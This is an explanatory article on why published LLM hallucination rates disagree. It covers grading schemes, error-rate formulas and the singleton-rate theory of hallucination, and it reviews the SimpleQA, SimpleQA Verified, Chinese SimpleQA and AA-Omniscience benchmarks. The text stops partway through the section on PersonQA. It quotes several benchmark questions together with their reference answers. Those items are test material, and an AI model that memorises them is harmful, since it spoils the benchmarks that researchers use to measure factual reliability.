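# Hallucination rates and question difficulty: why simple lookup tests and expert-level tests disagree

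## What a hallucination rate counts

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text based on patterns in the text they learned from. Some of what they generate is fluent and plausible but false, which researchers call hallucination. To measure a model's hallucination rate, a tester gives it a fixed set of questions or tasks, checks every response, and calculates how often it hallucinated, as a percentage. AI companies and independent testing firms publish these rates as evidence of how reliable a model's statements are.

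Published hallucination rates for the same model can differ widely, as they do for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of results from real ChatGPT use with web browsing available, reports that 4.5% of the reasoning version's claims were incorrect. Vectara, which sells software for detecting hallucinations, found a rate above 10% when GPT-5 summarized articles. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 81% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, on expert-level questions that it had to answer from memory.

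The model hallucinates on about one item in twenty by one measure and four items in five by another, and both figures are correct. The tests used different questions and gave the model different access to outside information. The testers also counted different things and divided by different totals, which is easy to miss because all three call the result a "hallucination rate".

### False, or only unsupported

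A hallucination is a plausible statement that a model presents as true but that is false or unsupported by the source the model was given. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, uses the term factuality hallucination for text that conflicts with knowledge about the world, and faithfulness hallucination for text that departs from the material supplied with the request. *HAD* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, covers both types by defining a hallucination as output that seems credible but is factually incorrect or unfaithful to its context. Researchers still disagree about where to draw the boundaries.

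*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates unfaithfulness with a news article stating that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A model's summary of the article states that the agency rejected the vaccine. That summary is both unfaithful and false, but a summary can be one without the other. If the article never gave the vaccine's trade name, Ervebo, a summary that added it would be accurate but unsupported by the article. A faithful summary of a mistaken article repeats the mistake.

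Vectara's test measures only faithfulness to a source text. The model is given an article and told to summarize it without drawing on its own knowledge. A separate detection model then scores the summary for consistency with the article, and the hallucination rate is the share of articles whose summaries fail. GPT-5's result is therefore evidence of how closely it sticks to a text, with little bearing on what it remembers. In tests of factual recall, the model gets a question and no document, and the tester compares its reply with a reference answer. The simple lookup and expert-level tests that give such different results for the same model are both recall tests.

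A hallucination rate also depends on whether claims or responses are counted. OpenAI's chart shows that 4.5% of GPT-5's individual claims were incorrect and that 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. The average response also contained 7.2 correct claims, so a 4.5% error rate per claim means roughly one incorrect claim for every three responses. Most of those errors must have been minor or concentrated in a few responses. Short-answer tests don't have this problem because each question asks for a single fact.

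### Four grades for an answer

When a question asks for one fact, the grader, usually another language model, has only a few grades to choose from. Jackson and colleagues use four. One of their sample questions asks for the heating value of coal coke, a fuel made from coal, in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, so the grader marks "24.8" correct and "28.0" wrong. It marks "25" partially correct, because that answer is accurate but less precise than the question requires. If the model replies that it is not certain of the value without checking a source, the grader marks the question as not attempted, which is called an abstention.

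OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), which announced a widely used set of short lookup questions, describes a scheme that grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, with no partial credit. For a question about which Dutch player scored in a World Cup match, an answer that names the right player and then adds a wrong one is incorrect, even if the model hedges the second name. "I don't know" and advice to look the answer up both count as not attempted.

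Some answers are hard to classify. Under the grading instructions for AA-Omniscience, an answer that disclaims knowledge of who devised a thought experiment, but then suggests two names, one of them correct, counts as not attempted. An answer that gives a software library's version as "1.5" when the reference answer is "1.5.0" counts as incorrect rather than partially correct. Another grader could reasonably decide either case differently, which would change the model's hallucination rate even though its answers were the same.

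### Five measures from the same four numbers

Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* the number partially correct, *w* the number wrong and *a* the number of abstentions. The total number of questions is *N* = *c* + *p* + *w* + *a*. Testers report five main measures:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | *c* / *N* |
| Overall error rate | *w* / *N* |
| Error rate among attempted answers | *w* / (*c* + *p* + *w*) |
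| Conditional hallucination rate | *w* / (*p* + *w* + *a*) |
| Net score | 100 × (*c* − *w*) / *N* |

The three error measures share a numerator, and each of them, or a close equivalent, has been called a "hallucination rate". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the phrase for the overall error rate. Vectara's figure resembles the error rate among attempted answers, because it excludes articles the model declined to summarize. AA-Omniscience uses the conditional rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't get right, including those it answered partially or not at all.

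The net score, which Jackson and colleagues first published as the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds, so guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more likely right than wrong. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in the original paper.

How much the choice of formula matters depends on how often a model abstains. OpenAI reports that its small reasoning model o4-mini answered 24% of SimpleQA questions correctly, answered 75% wrongly and abstained on 1%. Its overall error rate is 75%, its error rate among attempted answers is 76%, and its conditional rate is 99%. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini answered slightly fewer correctly, 22%, but answered only 26% wrongly and abstained on 52%. Its three rates are 26%, 54% and 33%, so a "hallucination rate"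 for a model like this is hard to interpret without the formula.

The choice of formula can also change which of two models looks better. On AA-Omniscience, Anthropic's small model Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% accuracy and a conditional rate of 26%, against 39% and 81% for GPT-5. Those figures imply that Haiku was wrong on about 22% of all questions and GPT-5 on about 49%. Leaving partial answers aside, a little over half of the answers each model gave were wrong. Haiku looks far more trustworthy by the conditional rate because it declined to answer more often, so the 26% is no reason to believe an answer it did give.

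### Splitting the error rate in two

The calculation for Haiku and GPT-5 rests on a simple identity. Start with the overall error rate, *w* / *N*, then multiply and divide by the number of questions the model did not get right:

*w* / *N* = [(*p* + *w* + *a*) / *N*] × [*w* / (*p* + *w* + *a*)]

The first bracket is the share of questions missed, or 1 − accuracy. The second is the conditional hallucination rate. Hence:

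overall error rate = (1 − accuracy) × conditional hallucination rate

For GPT-5 this gives 0.61 × 0.81, or about 0.49. The 49% and 81% figures differ only in their denominators. The gap between 49% and the 4.5% on ChatGPT traffic comes from different questions, web browsing, and counting claims instead of answers.

In this identity, harder questions raise the share of questions missed, more or less by definition. If there are no partial answers, every missed question is either a wrong answer or an abstention, so the conditional rate is 1 − *a* / (*N* − *c*), or one minus the share of missed questions on which the model abstained. Difficulty can change this rate only by changing how often the model abstains when it does not have the answer. A model that never abstains has a conditional rate of 100% on any test where it makes a mistake, even if it gets 99 questions out of 100 right.

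Among recent models, higher accuracy doesn't always come with a lower conditional rate. Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark, lists Claude Fable 5.1 on its current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. Fable must therefore have answered about 22% of the questions wrong, for a conditional rate of roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon has a conditional rate of 11% and a net score of 54, which imply an accuracy near 59% and wrong answers on below 5% of the questions. Gemini gets fewer questions right than Fable, but its net score is higher because it gives far fewer wrong answers.

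Reading accuracy as knowledge and the conditional rate as restraint can mislead, because a model that guesses more will sometimes guess right, which also raises its accuracy. Anthropic observed this in 2026 with Claude Mythos 5.1, which abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, when answering factual questions without access to sources. It gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

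### A worked example

Suppose a tester gives one model 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, with the results below.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90 | 40 |
| Partially correct | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | 8 | 36 |
| Not attempted | 2 | 24 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 40% |
| Overall error rate | 8% | 36% |
| Error rate among attempted answers | 8/98, about 8% | 36/76, about 47% |
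| Conditional hallucination rate | 8/10 = 80% | 36/60 = 60% |
| Net score | 82 | 4 |

The overall error rate is four and a half times as high on the hard questions as on the easy ones, and the error rate among attempted answers is nearly six times as high. The conditional rate is lower on the hard questions, because the model abstains on 24 of the 60 it doesn't answer correctly, compared with 2 of 10 on the easy set.

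The identity reconciles these results. The share of questions missed rises sixfold, from 10% to 60%, while the conditional rate falls by a quarter. The number of wrong answers is therefore 4.5 times as large, 36 instead of 8. If the model had abstained on the same share of missed questions as before, it would have given 48 wrong answers on the hard set. To keep wrong answers at 8, it would have had to abstain on 52 of the 60 questions it missed.

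A reader might see only two published numbers for this model, an overall error rate of 8% on the easy test and a conditional rate of 60% on the hard test. How much of the 52-point gap comes from difficulty depends on whether the questions or the formula change first. If the questions change first, the harder questions add 28 points (8% to 36%) and the change of formula adds 24 (36% to 60%). If the formula changes first, it adds 72 points (8% to 80%) and the harder questions subtract 20 (80% to 60%). Both calculations are correct, so the effect of difficulty has no single value until someone fixes the formula, and comparisons that leave the formula open are of little use.

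The conditional rate falls on hard questions in this example, but it would have risen to 95% with 40 right, 57 wrong and 3 abstentions. OpenAI offers one reason it might fall in some cases. A model with no knowledge of Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with a little knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. By extension, a question wholly outside a model's knowledge may be easier to decline than one partly within it. Experiments would have to show whether real models behave this way, and the result could well depend on what makes the questions hard.

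### What makes a question difficult

Testers use "difficult" for several different properties, including the precision a question requires. A model may correctly give the energy content of coal coke as about 25 million British thermal units per ton but miss a question that requires the first decimal place. The added precision makes the question harder without making the fact more obscure. A model that can produce only the approximate figure will plausibly attempt an answer rather than abstain.

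Other questions are hard because their answers are in specialist sources. One sample question in AA-Omniscience is which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 case before the Arkansas Supreme Court. Jackson and colleagues aimed for questions that only an expert in the field could answer. Such a question takes almost no reasoning, so answering it depends on whether the model has retained the fact.

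Some questions need reasoning. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes HLE-Diamond, a refined version of the expert-level test Humanity's Last Exam, as 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. On a reasoning question, a model may recall every relevant fact and still combine them incorrectly. A grader that checks only the final answer marks both a slip in a derivation and an invented date as wrong, although only the invented date is a failure of recall.

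A test can also be hard because its makers kept the questions that existing models fail. Its difficulty is then relative to those models, and the selection can distort the rates. For SimpleQA, OpenAI required most questions to induce a hallucination from either GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. A question that both models declined to answer would not have met that requirement. The filter therefore favoured wrong answers over abstentions, which raises the conditional rate for those two models as well as lowering their accuracy. How much the bias affects other models depends on how similar their mistakes are.

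Finally, a fact may be hard because it appears rarely in a model's training text. OpenAI gives the example of a pet's birthday. Spelling follows rules that a model can learn from millions of examples, but no pattern in the rest of the data helps it predict an arbitrary date. Rare facts are often specialist ones, since few people write about subjects such as minor court cases, but some, like a pet's birthday, require no expertise.

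## Why rarely repeated facts produce more errors: the theory

In May 2025, Adam Kalai of OpenAI and other researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, probably because it appears many times in their training text, while Kalai's appears rarely or never.

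At OpenAI, Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang turned that explanation into a theorem with Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. Their work came out as a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published it in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The theorem sets a minimum error rate for a model straight after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns the patterns of a large body of text. The minimum need not hold after later training, such as training to follow instructions.

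### From judging statements to generating them

The argument starts with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid, which looks easier than writing one. Let *V* be the set of plausible statements that are valid and *E* the set of those that are errors. A tester draws half the items from the source of the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and half at random from *E*. The misclassification rate is the share of items that a classifier labels wrongly.

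Any language model can act as this classifier, because it assigns a probability to every statement it might generate. The rule is to label a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. Theorem 1 then links the misclassification rate to the error rate, which is the probability that the model generates an error:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

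The factor of two appears because accepting false statements and rejecting valid ones both imply generated errors. If the classifier accepts a fraction *f* of the false statements, it accepts *f* × |*E*| statements, each of which the model generates with a probability above 1/|*E*|. These statements make up at least a fraction *f* of what the model generates.

Rejected valid statements contribute errors less directly. Suppose they make up a fraction *r* of the source text. If the model's probabilities match the source overall, about the same fraction of its output must fall below the threshold. At most |*V*| valid statements fall there, each with a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so they account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the output, which is very little. The rest of the output below the threshold must be errors. The total error rate is therefore at least about *f* + *r*. Half the test items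 were valid and half false, so the misclassification rate is (*f* + *r*)/2, and the error rate is at least about twice that.

The correction |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are far more wrong responses than valid ones. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know".

The other correction, *δ*, measures miscalibration, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the source text that does. OpenAI argues that pretraining makes *δ* small. If the model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, multiplying all their probabilities by a common factor would improve its predictions. Training should already have made such a simple improvement. Measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice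 questions fit this account, since the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

The theorem would be false without *δ*, because some models never err. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no mistakes, and neither does one that only recites its error-free training text. If 20% of the output from the source of that text is new, the reciting model's *δ* is about 20%, because it never produces anything new. That is enough to cancel the theorem's minimum error rate.

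### Facts with no pattern

Theorem 3 applies this result to arbitrary facts, such as a pet's birthday. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a list of possible answers, independently of the answers to other questions. Questions vary in how often they come up, and the training text sometimes contains "I don't know" in place of the answer.

If the training text never answers a question, nothing the model learned can depend on the answer. The proof can therefore treat the answer as if it were picked at random after training. On such a question the classifier can do no better than a coin flip, so its misclassification rate is one half, and by Theorem 1 the model's error rate is close to 100%. For example, a blind guess at a birthday is wrong 364 times in 365. A calibrated model's overall error rate must therefore be at least about as high as the probability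 of being asked a question whose answer was missing from the training text, which statisticians call the missing mass.

Nobody can measure the missing mass directly, because it concerns what the sample left out. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate it as the share of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once, called singletons. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953. Suppose that of ten training examples that give birthdays, five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and two are obituaries of different people whom no other example mentions. Two of the ten examples are singletons, so the estimated chance that the next example will be about someone new is 20%.

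This works because the share of singletons measures how often an example's fact is new compared with the rest of the sample. If we remove one of the ten examples at random, its fact is missing from the other nine only if the example was a singleton, which happens two times in ten.

The singleton rate, *sr*, is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, *n*. It is a share of examples, not of people: half of the four people above are singletons, but the rate is 20%. If every question has *L* possible wrong answers, Theorem 3 says that, with at least 99% probability,

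error rate ≥ *sr* − 2/*L* − (35 + 6 ln *n*)/√*n* − *δ*

The term with the logarithm allows for an unrepresentative sample. Where questions differ in their number of wrong answers, *L* is the smallest. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also proves that the minimum is close to the best possible, by constructing a calibrated model with

error rate ≤ *sr* − *sr*/(*L* + 1) + 13/√*n*

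where *L* is now the largest number of wrong answers to any question.

This model memorizes every answer in the training text, including the singletons, so all its errors concern facts missing from that text. A high singleton rate indicates that many other facts are missing, but the theorem does not imply that the model will get the singletons wrong. The model also answers each question with "I don't know" exactly as often as that answer appears in the source text, whether or not it has the answer. People rarely write that they don't know a stranger's birthday, so a model calibrated in this way rarely gives that answer to such questions.

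### Birthdays and capitals

In OpenAI's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of them wrong. The correction terms lower this minimum considerably when there is little data. With perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum is about 8% for a million training examples and about 19% for a billion.

Country capitals are also arbitrary, since no rule makes Australia's capital Canberra rather than Sydney. But there are only about 200 countries, so a million examples about capitals can contain at most 200 singletons, a rate of 0.02%. The formula then gives a minimum below zero, so it doesn't require any errors. The constructed model would get at most 1.3% wrong. In this theory, capitals differ from birthdays in how often each fact is repeated, not in the form of the question.

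These rates are averages that weight each question by how often it comes up in the source text, and a benchmark weights questions differently. In the ten-example count, Einstein and Curie account for 80% of the mentions, but a difficult test would leave them out. If a test asked only for birthdays missing from the training text, a model that always answered would get nearly all of them wrong, even if the singleton rate were 1%. The singleton rate alone therefore cannot predict a model's score on SimpleQA or AA-Omniscience.

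### How realistic the assumptions are

The theorem grew out of an earlier result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which considered a model that simply generates text, with no questions to answer and no option to abstain. One example is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. If half of all such posts appear once in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of the ones it writes.

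Giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination, according to Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*. They kept the earlier paper's assumptions that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under these assumptions, any model that gives some probability to statements outside its training data will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. A larger training set alone does not fix this. Poor calibration helps only if the model also limits itself to statements in its training data.

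The hardest assumption to accept is that all unseen statements are equally likely. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that under this assumption a model could discover almost nothing, because no new truth could look more plausible than a new falsehood. They add a set of candidate statements that the training data makes plausible but doesn't prove or rule out. If each candidate is as likely to be true as false, a model that generates them should make, on average, one discovery per hallucination. In their experiments on materials science and genomics, training sets with more facts that appeared only once led to more discoveries.

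Many benchmark questions fall between birthdays and scientific hypotheses. A model asked which county contained a farm in an Arkansas court case has only 75 counties to choose from, and other details may narrow the choice. Near-certain error on unseen facts is therefore a worst case. The theory also leaves out two factors that OpenAI expects to push error rates above the theoretical minimum. Training text contains falsehoods, which models repeat, and real questions can differ from those in the training text.

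### Testing the link

Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the main experimental test in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They began with bigram models, very simple language models that predict each item from the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 movie records and then had it generate 10,000 records of its own. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, the title, the director, the genre and the year. They set the singleton rate by changing how often training records repeated. As the singleton rate increased from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

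The line is only half as steep as it would be if the hallucination rate equaled the singleton rate. This is consistent with the theorem, because calibration got worse as singletons became more common, and the theorem subtracts calibration error from the minimum hallucination rate. But the singleton rate alone was a poor guide to the size of the effect. The exact relationship varied so much between types of model that Miao and Kearns tested only its direction.

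They then fine-tuned four small transformer models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with fewer singletons hallucinated less and had better recall. To test the calibration term separately, they held the singleton rate at about 28% and repeated 5% of the training examples ten times late in training. This made the smaller T5 model overconfident about those examples, and its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. Poor calibration lowers the theoretical minimum hallucination rate, but a model's actual rate can still be well above it.

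The 40% reduction was in biographies that the model wrote freely. When the researchers gave it a name and asked it to complete a fact, which is much closer to a benchmark question, its error rate settled at about the level it had reached before the repetition, whereas without the repetition it kept falling. So a change that makes a model's free writing more truthful may not improve its score on a recall test.

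All four models are tiny by current standards, and they learned the biographies during fine-tuning, not pretraining. The study is therefore good evidence that more singletons lead to more hallucination, but only weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a large commercial model. It is also not fully independent of the theory, because the published version lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", presumably Kalai and Vempala.

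### Errors about facts the model has seen

The singleton account does not explain fabricated references well. Most articles and books appear in several places, such as indexes, CVs and other articles' bibliographies, so few of them should be singletons. Kalai and Vempala accept that their theorem gives no statistical reason for a model to invent references. Models still do, and in one case a court fined lawyers $5,000 over legal research that contained invented cases. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be a cause, because even if a model has far more parameters than there are articles, those parameters must also store everything else.

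Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, worked out what limited capacity implies. Suppose a model has seen the answers to a fraction *s* of all questions, each question has *K* equally likely answers, and the model can store *b* bits per answer it has seen. Then

error rate ≥ *s* × *D*(*b*) + (1 − *s*) × (1 − 1/*K*)

where *D*(*b*) is the lowest possible error rate on seen facts at that level of storage. The rest of the formula is blind guessing on unseen facts. With ten possible answers, perfect recall takes about 3.3 bits per fact, so 160 bits are enough for 48 facts. If the model has to fit 100 facts into the same space, it will get more than a quarter of them wrong, even though it has seen every one. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they taught random facts to Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, through a small set of trainable parameters. Errors on the taught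 facts rose with the number of facts, and more trainable parameters delayed the rise.

Limited capacity is a second reason that rare facts produce more errors. According to *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026), compression-based theories explain why a model short of space can favour frequent knowledge over rare facts. A fact that appears five times is not a singleton, but the model may still fail to store it while storing one that appears five thousand times. On this view, errors should decline gradually as facts become more common, whereas the singleton theorem only distinguishes facts in the training text from facts absent from it.

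Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, offer the most direct challenge to OpenAI's claim that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. They studied a model that has seen every fact and only has to tell the facts from everything else. They proved that when memory is limited, assigning high confidence to all the facts and some falsehoods is more efficient than forgetting some facts or being mildly unsure of everything. They saw the same tendency in small models trained on random strings and in larger ones fine-tuned on real book numbers (ISBNs).

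If Guo and Li are right, a model can't always abstain when uncertain, because some of its false beliefs come with as much confidence as its true ones. This is compatible with OpenAI's claim that hallucination is avoidable. OpenAI's example is a system that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. That system stores its facts outside the model, and Guo and Li agree that outside storage removes the limit. The disagreement matters most for recall tests, where a model has no outside storage.

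Some errors have little to do with rare facts or storage. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. OpenAI attributes the error to a "poor model", meaning one badly suited to the task. Part of the difficulty is that language models process text in chunks of several letters. Theorem 1 covers such errors because it applies whatever the reason for the misclassification, but Theorem 3 does not. Singleton rates are therefore a poor guide to errors on the reasoning questions in an expert-level test.

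### What this predicts about harder questions

For questions of pure recall, the theory predicts that if a model answers everything, its error rate will rise as the facts become rarer. It does not predict whether a model will answer. A pretrained model abstains about as often as abstentions appear in its source text, but later training can raise or lower that rate. Most benchmarks reward guessing by giving no credit for "I don't know".

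The theory can account for a higher overall error rate on rarer facts, as long as the model keeps guessing. But the published conditional hallucination rates depend on how often the model abstains when it lacks the answer, and neither theorem covers that.

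## Short lookup questions: SimpleQA and its revisions

By 2024 the best-known tests of factual recall had become too easy. TriviaQA, from 2017, has about 650,000 human-collected items, and Natural Questions, from 2019, has 3,610 questions from real-world use, according to *Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025). In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) call both tests saturated, meaning that leading models score too high for the results to separate them. OpenAI released their replacement, SimpleQA, in October 2024. It has 4,326 short questions, and none of the eight models in the original paper answered half of them correctly.

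SimpleQA's questions are simple in that they are short and a grader can check the answers at a glance. They include who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno), which US television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* (KVOS-TV), and the exact date on which Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* went gold (October 23, 2018). Anyone with a search engine could probably find these answers in a few minutes, but very few people could give even one from memory.

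In the theory's terms, the answers to SimpleQA questions are long-tail facts, which are arbitrary and probably rare in training text. They are unlikely to be missing from it, because Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, but a fact can be in Wikipedia and almost nowhere else. Models' limited capacity to store facts may therefore explain errors on SimpleQA at least as well as gaps in the training text do.

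### How OpenAI chose the questions

OpenAI hired people it calls AI trainers to write the questions while browsing the web. Each question needed a single answer that would not change over time. For example, a trainer could ask in which city Barack and Michelle Obama met, but not where they met, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be right. The answer also had to be available by the end of 2023, so that models with later training data would have no advantage.

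Trainers then looked at answers from four OpenAI models and kept a question only if at least one answer was wrong. For most of the process, all four models were versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, OpenAI replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5, which let in slightly easier questions.

This filter can let through many questions that the models usually get right. If each of the four models has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly and their mistakes are independent, there is a 59% chance that at least one will be wrong and the question will pass. That helps explain how GPT-4o could answer 38% of the final set correctly.

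A filter based on OpenAI's models might have produced a test that is hard only for those models. Wei and colleagues checked this with Anthropic's Claude models, which also scored low. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 29% of the questions correctly. But it abstained on 35%, and it was right on 44.5% of the questions it did answer, compared with 38% for GPT-4o. The questions are hard for both companies' models, though the comparison doesn't rule out a modest bias against OpenAI's.

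### How reliable the answer key is

A second trainer answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer. OpenAI kept only questions where the two trainers agreed and their sources came from at least two websites. A third trainer then answered a random sample of 1,000 questions and matched the agreed answer on 94.4% of them.

Wei and colleagues reviewed the 56 mismatches by hand. In 15 cases the automatic grader had rejected a correct answer, and in 13 the third trainer had answered incompletely or contradicted the source they cited. The other 28 came from faulty questions. For example, reputable sources disagree about when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve, and John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the same exhibition in two different years. OpenAI estimated from these 28 cases that about 3% of the questions in the dataset are faulty.

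The true figure could be somewhat higher, since this check would miss an error that all three trainers took from the same web page. Three points hardly matter when the best model gets half the questions wrong, but they matter much more as models approach a perfect score.

### The first scores

These are five of the eight results in the original paper, as percentages of all questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
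|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 |

The two small models at the bottom answered very few questions correctly, but GPT-4o-mini gave wrong answers to 91% of the questions and Claude 3 Haiku to 20%. Both were given the same questions and graded by the same rules, so nearly all of that gap comes from how often they abstained.

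To rank models by a single number, Wei and colleagues used the F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are correct. With *c* correct answers, *w* wrong ones and *N* questions, it works out as

F = 2*c* / (*N* + *c* + *w*)

Guessing raises the expected F-score whenever the chance of being right is above half the current F-score, because each extra guess adds 1 to the denominator and, if right, 2 to the numerator. For GPT-4o, with an F-score of 38.4%, the threshold is about 19%, so even a guess with an 80% chance of being wrong raises the expected score. Under the net score, the threshold is 50%.

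The paper acknowledges a version of this flaw and credits Adam Kalai with pointing it out. It suggests subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer instead. With a penalty of nine points, a model would need to get more than 90% of its attempted answers right to score above zero, and none of the eight models came close.

Wei and colleagues also asked models each question 100 times. The more often a model repeated an answer, the more likely the answer was to be right, and for o1-preview an answer's frequency roughly matched its chance of being right. Inconsistent answers were therefore some sign of error, even in GPT-4o, which abstained on only 1% of the questions. When asked to state their confidence as a percentage, the models consistently overstated it.

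### SimpleQA Verified

SimpleQA soon became a standard test, and its flaws became more visible. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found that the trainers had often written the same kind of question. For example, 119 questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded. About a third of the answers were dates, so a model that was bad at dates would look bad at facts in general. The researchers, who work at Google, cut the set to 1,000 questions and tracked the F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model, as they did so.

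| Step | Questions left | F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' use of their content | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Remove questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5% |
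| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Remove questions that all leading models got right | 1,000 | 55.6% |

Most of the 3,326 discarded questions had nothing wrong with them. Only 145 were removed because their sources conflicted or did not support a single answer, but these made up 12% of the 1,218 questions that remained at that stage, four times the share of questions OpenAI estimated to be faulty.

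The two figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier steps had changed the mix of questions. When Haas and colleagues had to choose among similar questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. If the answer key is wrong, good models will tend to all be marked wrong, so this preference would have raised the share of faulty questions. Any test whose makers keep the questions that models fail runs the same risk.

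The new answer key also accepts numbers within about 5% of the reference answer for very large quantities and about 1% for medium ones, but still requires an exact match for small counts. The original grader had rejected an answer for the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 because it differed by 46 from the reference answer of 2,111,578. A response that lists several candidates without settling on one now counts as not attempted.

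The revisions barely changed the average model's score. Better labels and looser rules for numeric answers made the test easier, while removing easy questions made it harder. Some individual scores changed more. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, Claude Opus 4 lost 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 4.4, while o4-mini gained 2.9. GPT-4o was one of the three models used to pick hard questions, and the two Claude models are closely related to another, so this selection probably explains part of their losses. For the other nine models, the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

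### What another language changes

For *Chinese SimpleQA*, researchers at Alibaba and Nanjing University had a language model draft 10,000 questions from sources such as Wikipedia and the Chinese encyclopedia Baidu Baike. Automatic checks and human reviewers reduced these to 3,000. The difficulty filter removed a question only if all five test models answered it correctly. Two of the five were small, so one mistake by a weak model could keep an easy question in. That may be one reason GPT-4o answered 59% correctly, compared with 38% on the English test.

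The rankings also changed between the two tests. Among the twelve models that He and colleagues compared, ByteDance's Doubao-pro-32k rose from twelfth on the English test to second on the Chinese one, and GPT-4 fell from third to ninth. On questions about Chinese culture, Doubao had an F-score of 62% and o1-preview 46%. On natural science, o1-preview was slightly ahead, 72% to 70%. The most likely explanation is that the developers trained on different text. A fact that is rare in one model's training data can be common in another's, so the same question can be harder for one model than for another.

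### PersonQA and the o3 figures

OpenAI has also used PersonQA, an internal test on publicly available facts about people. It drew wide notice in April 2025, when OpenAI (2025) published the system card, or safety report, for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. The card reported hallucination rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, against 16% for the older o1. News coverage, such as Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors*, stressed that the rate had doubled from o1 to o3.

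The card doesn't define how the hallucination rate is calculated. If it is a share of all questions, as in OpenAI's later SimpleQA figures, then the questions left after counting correct and hallucinated answers should be abstentions. The last two rows below depend on that assumption.

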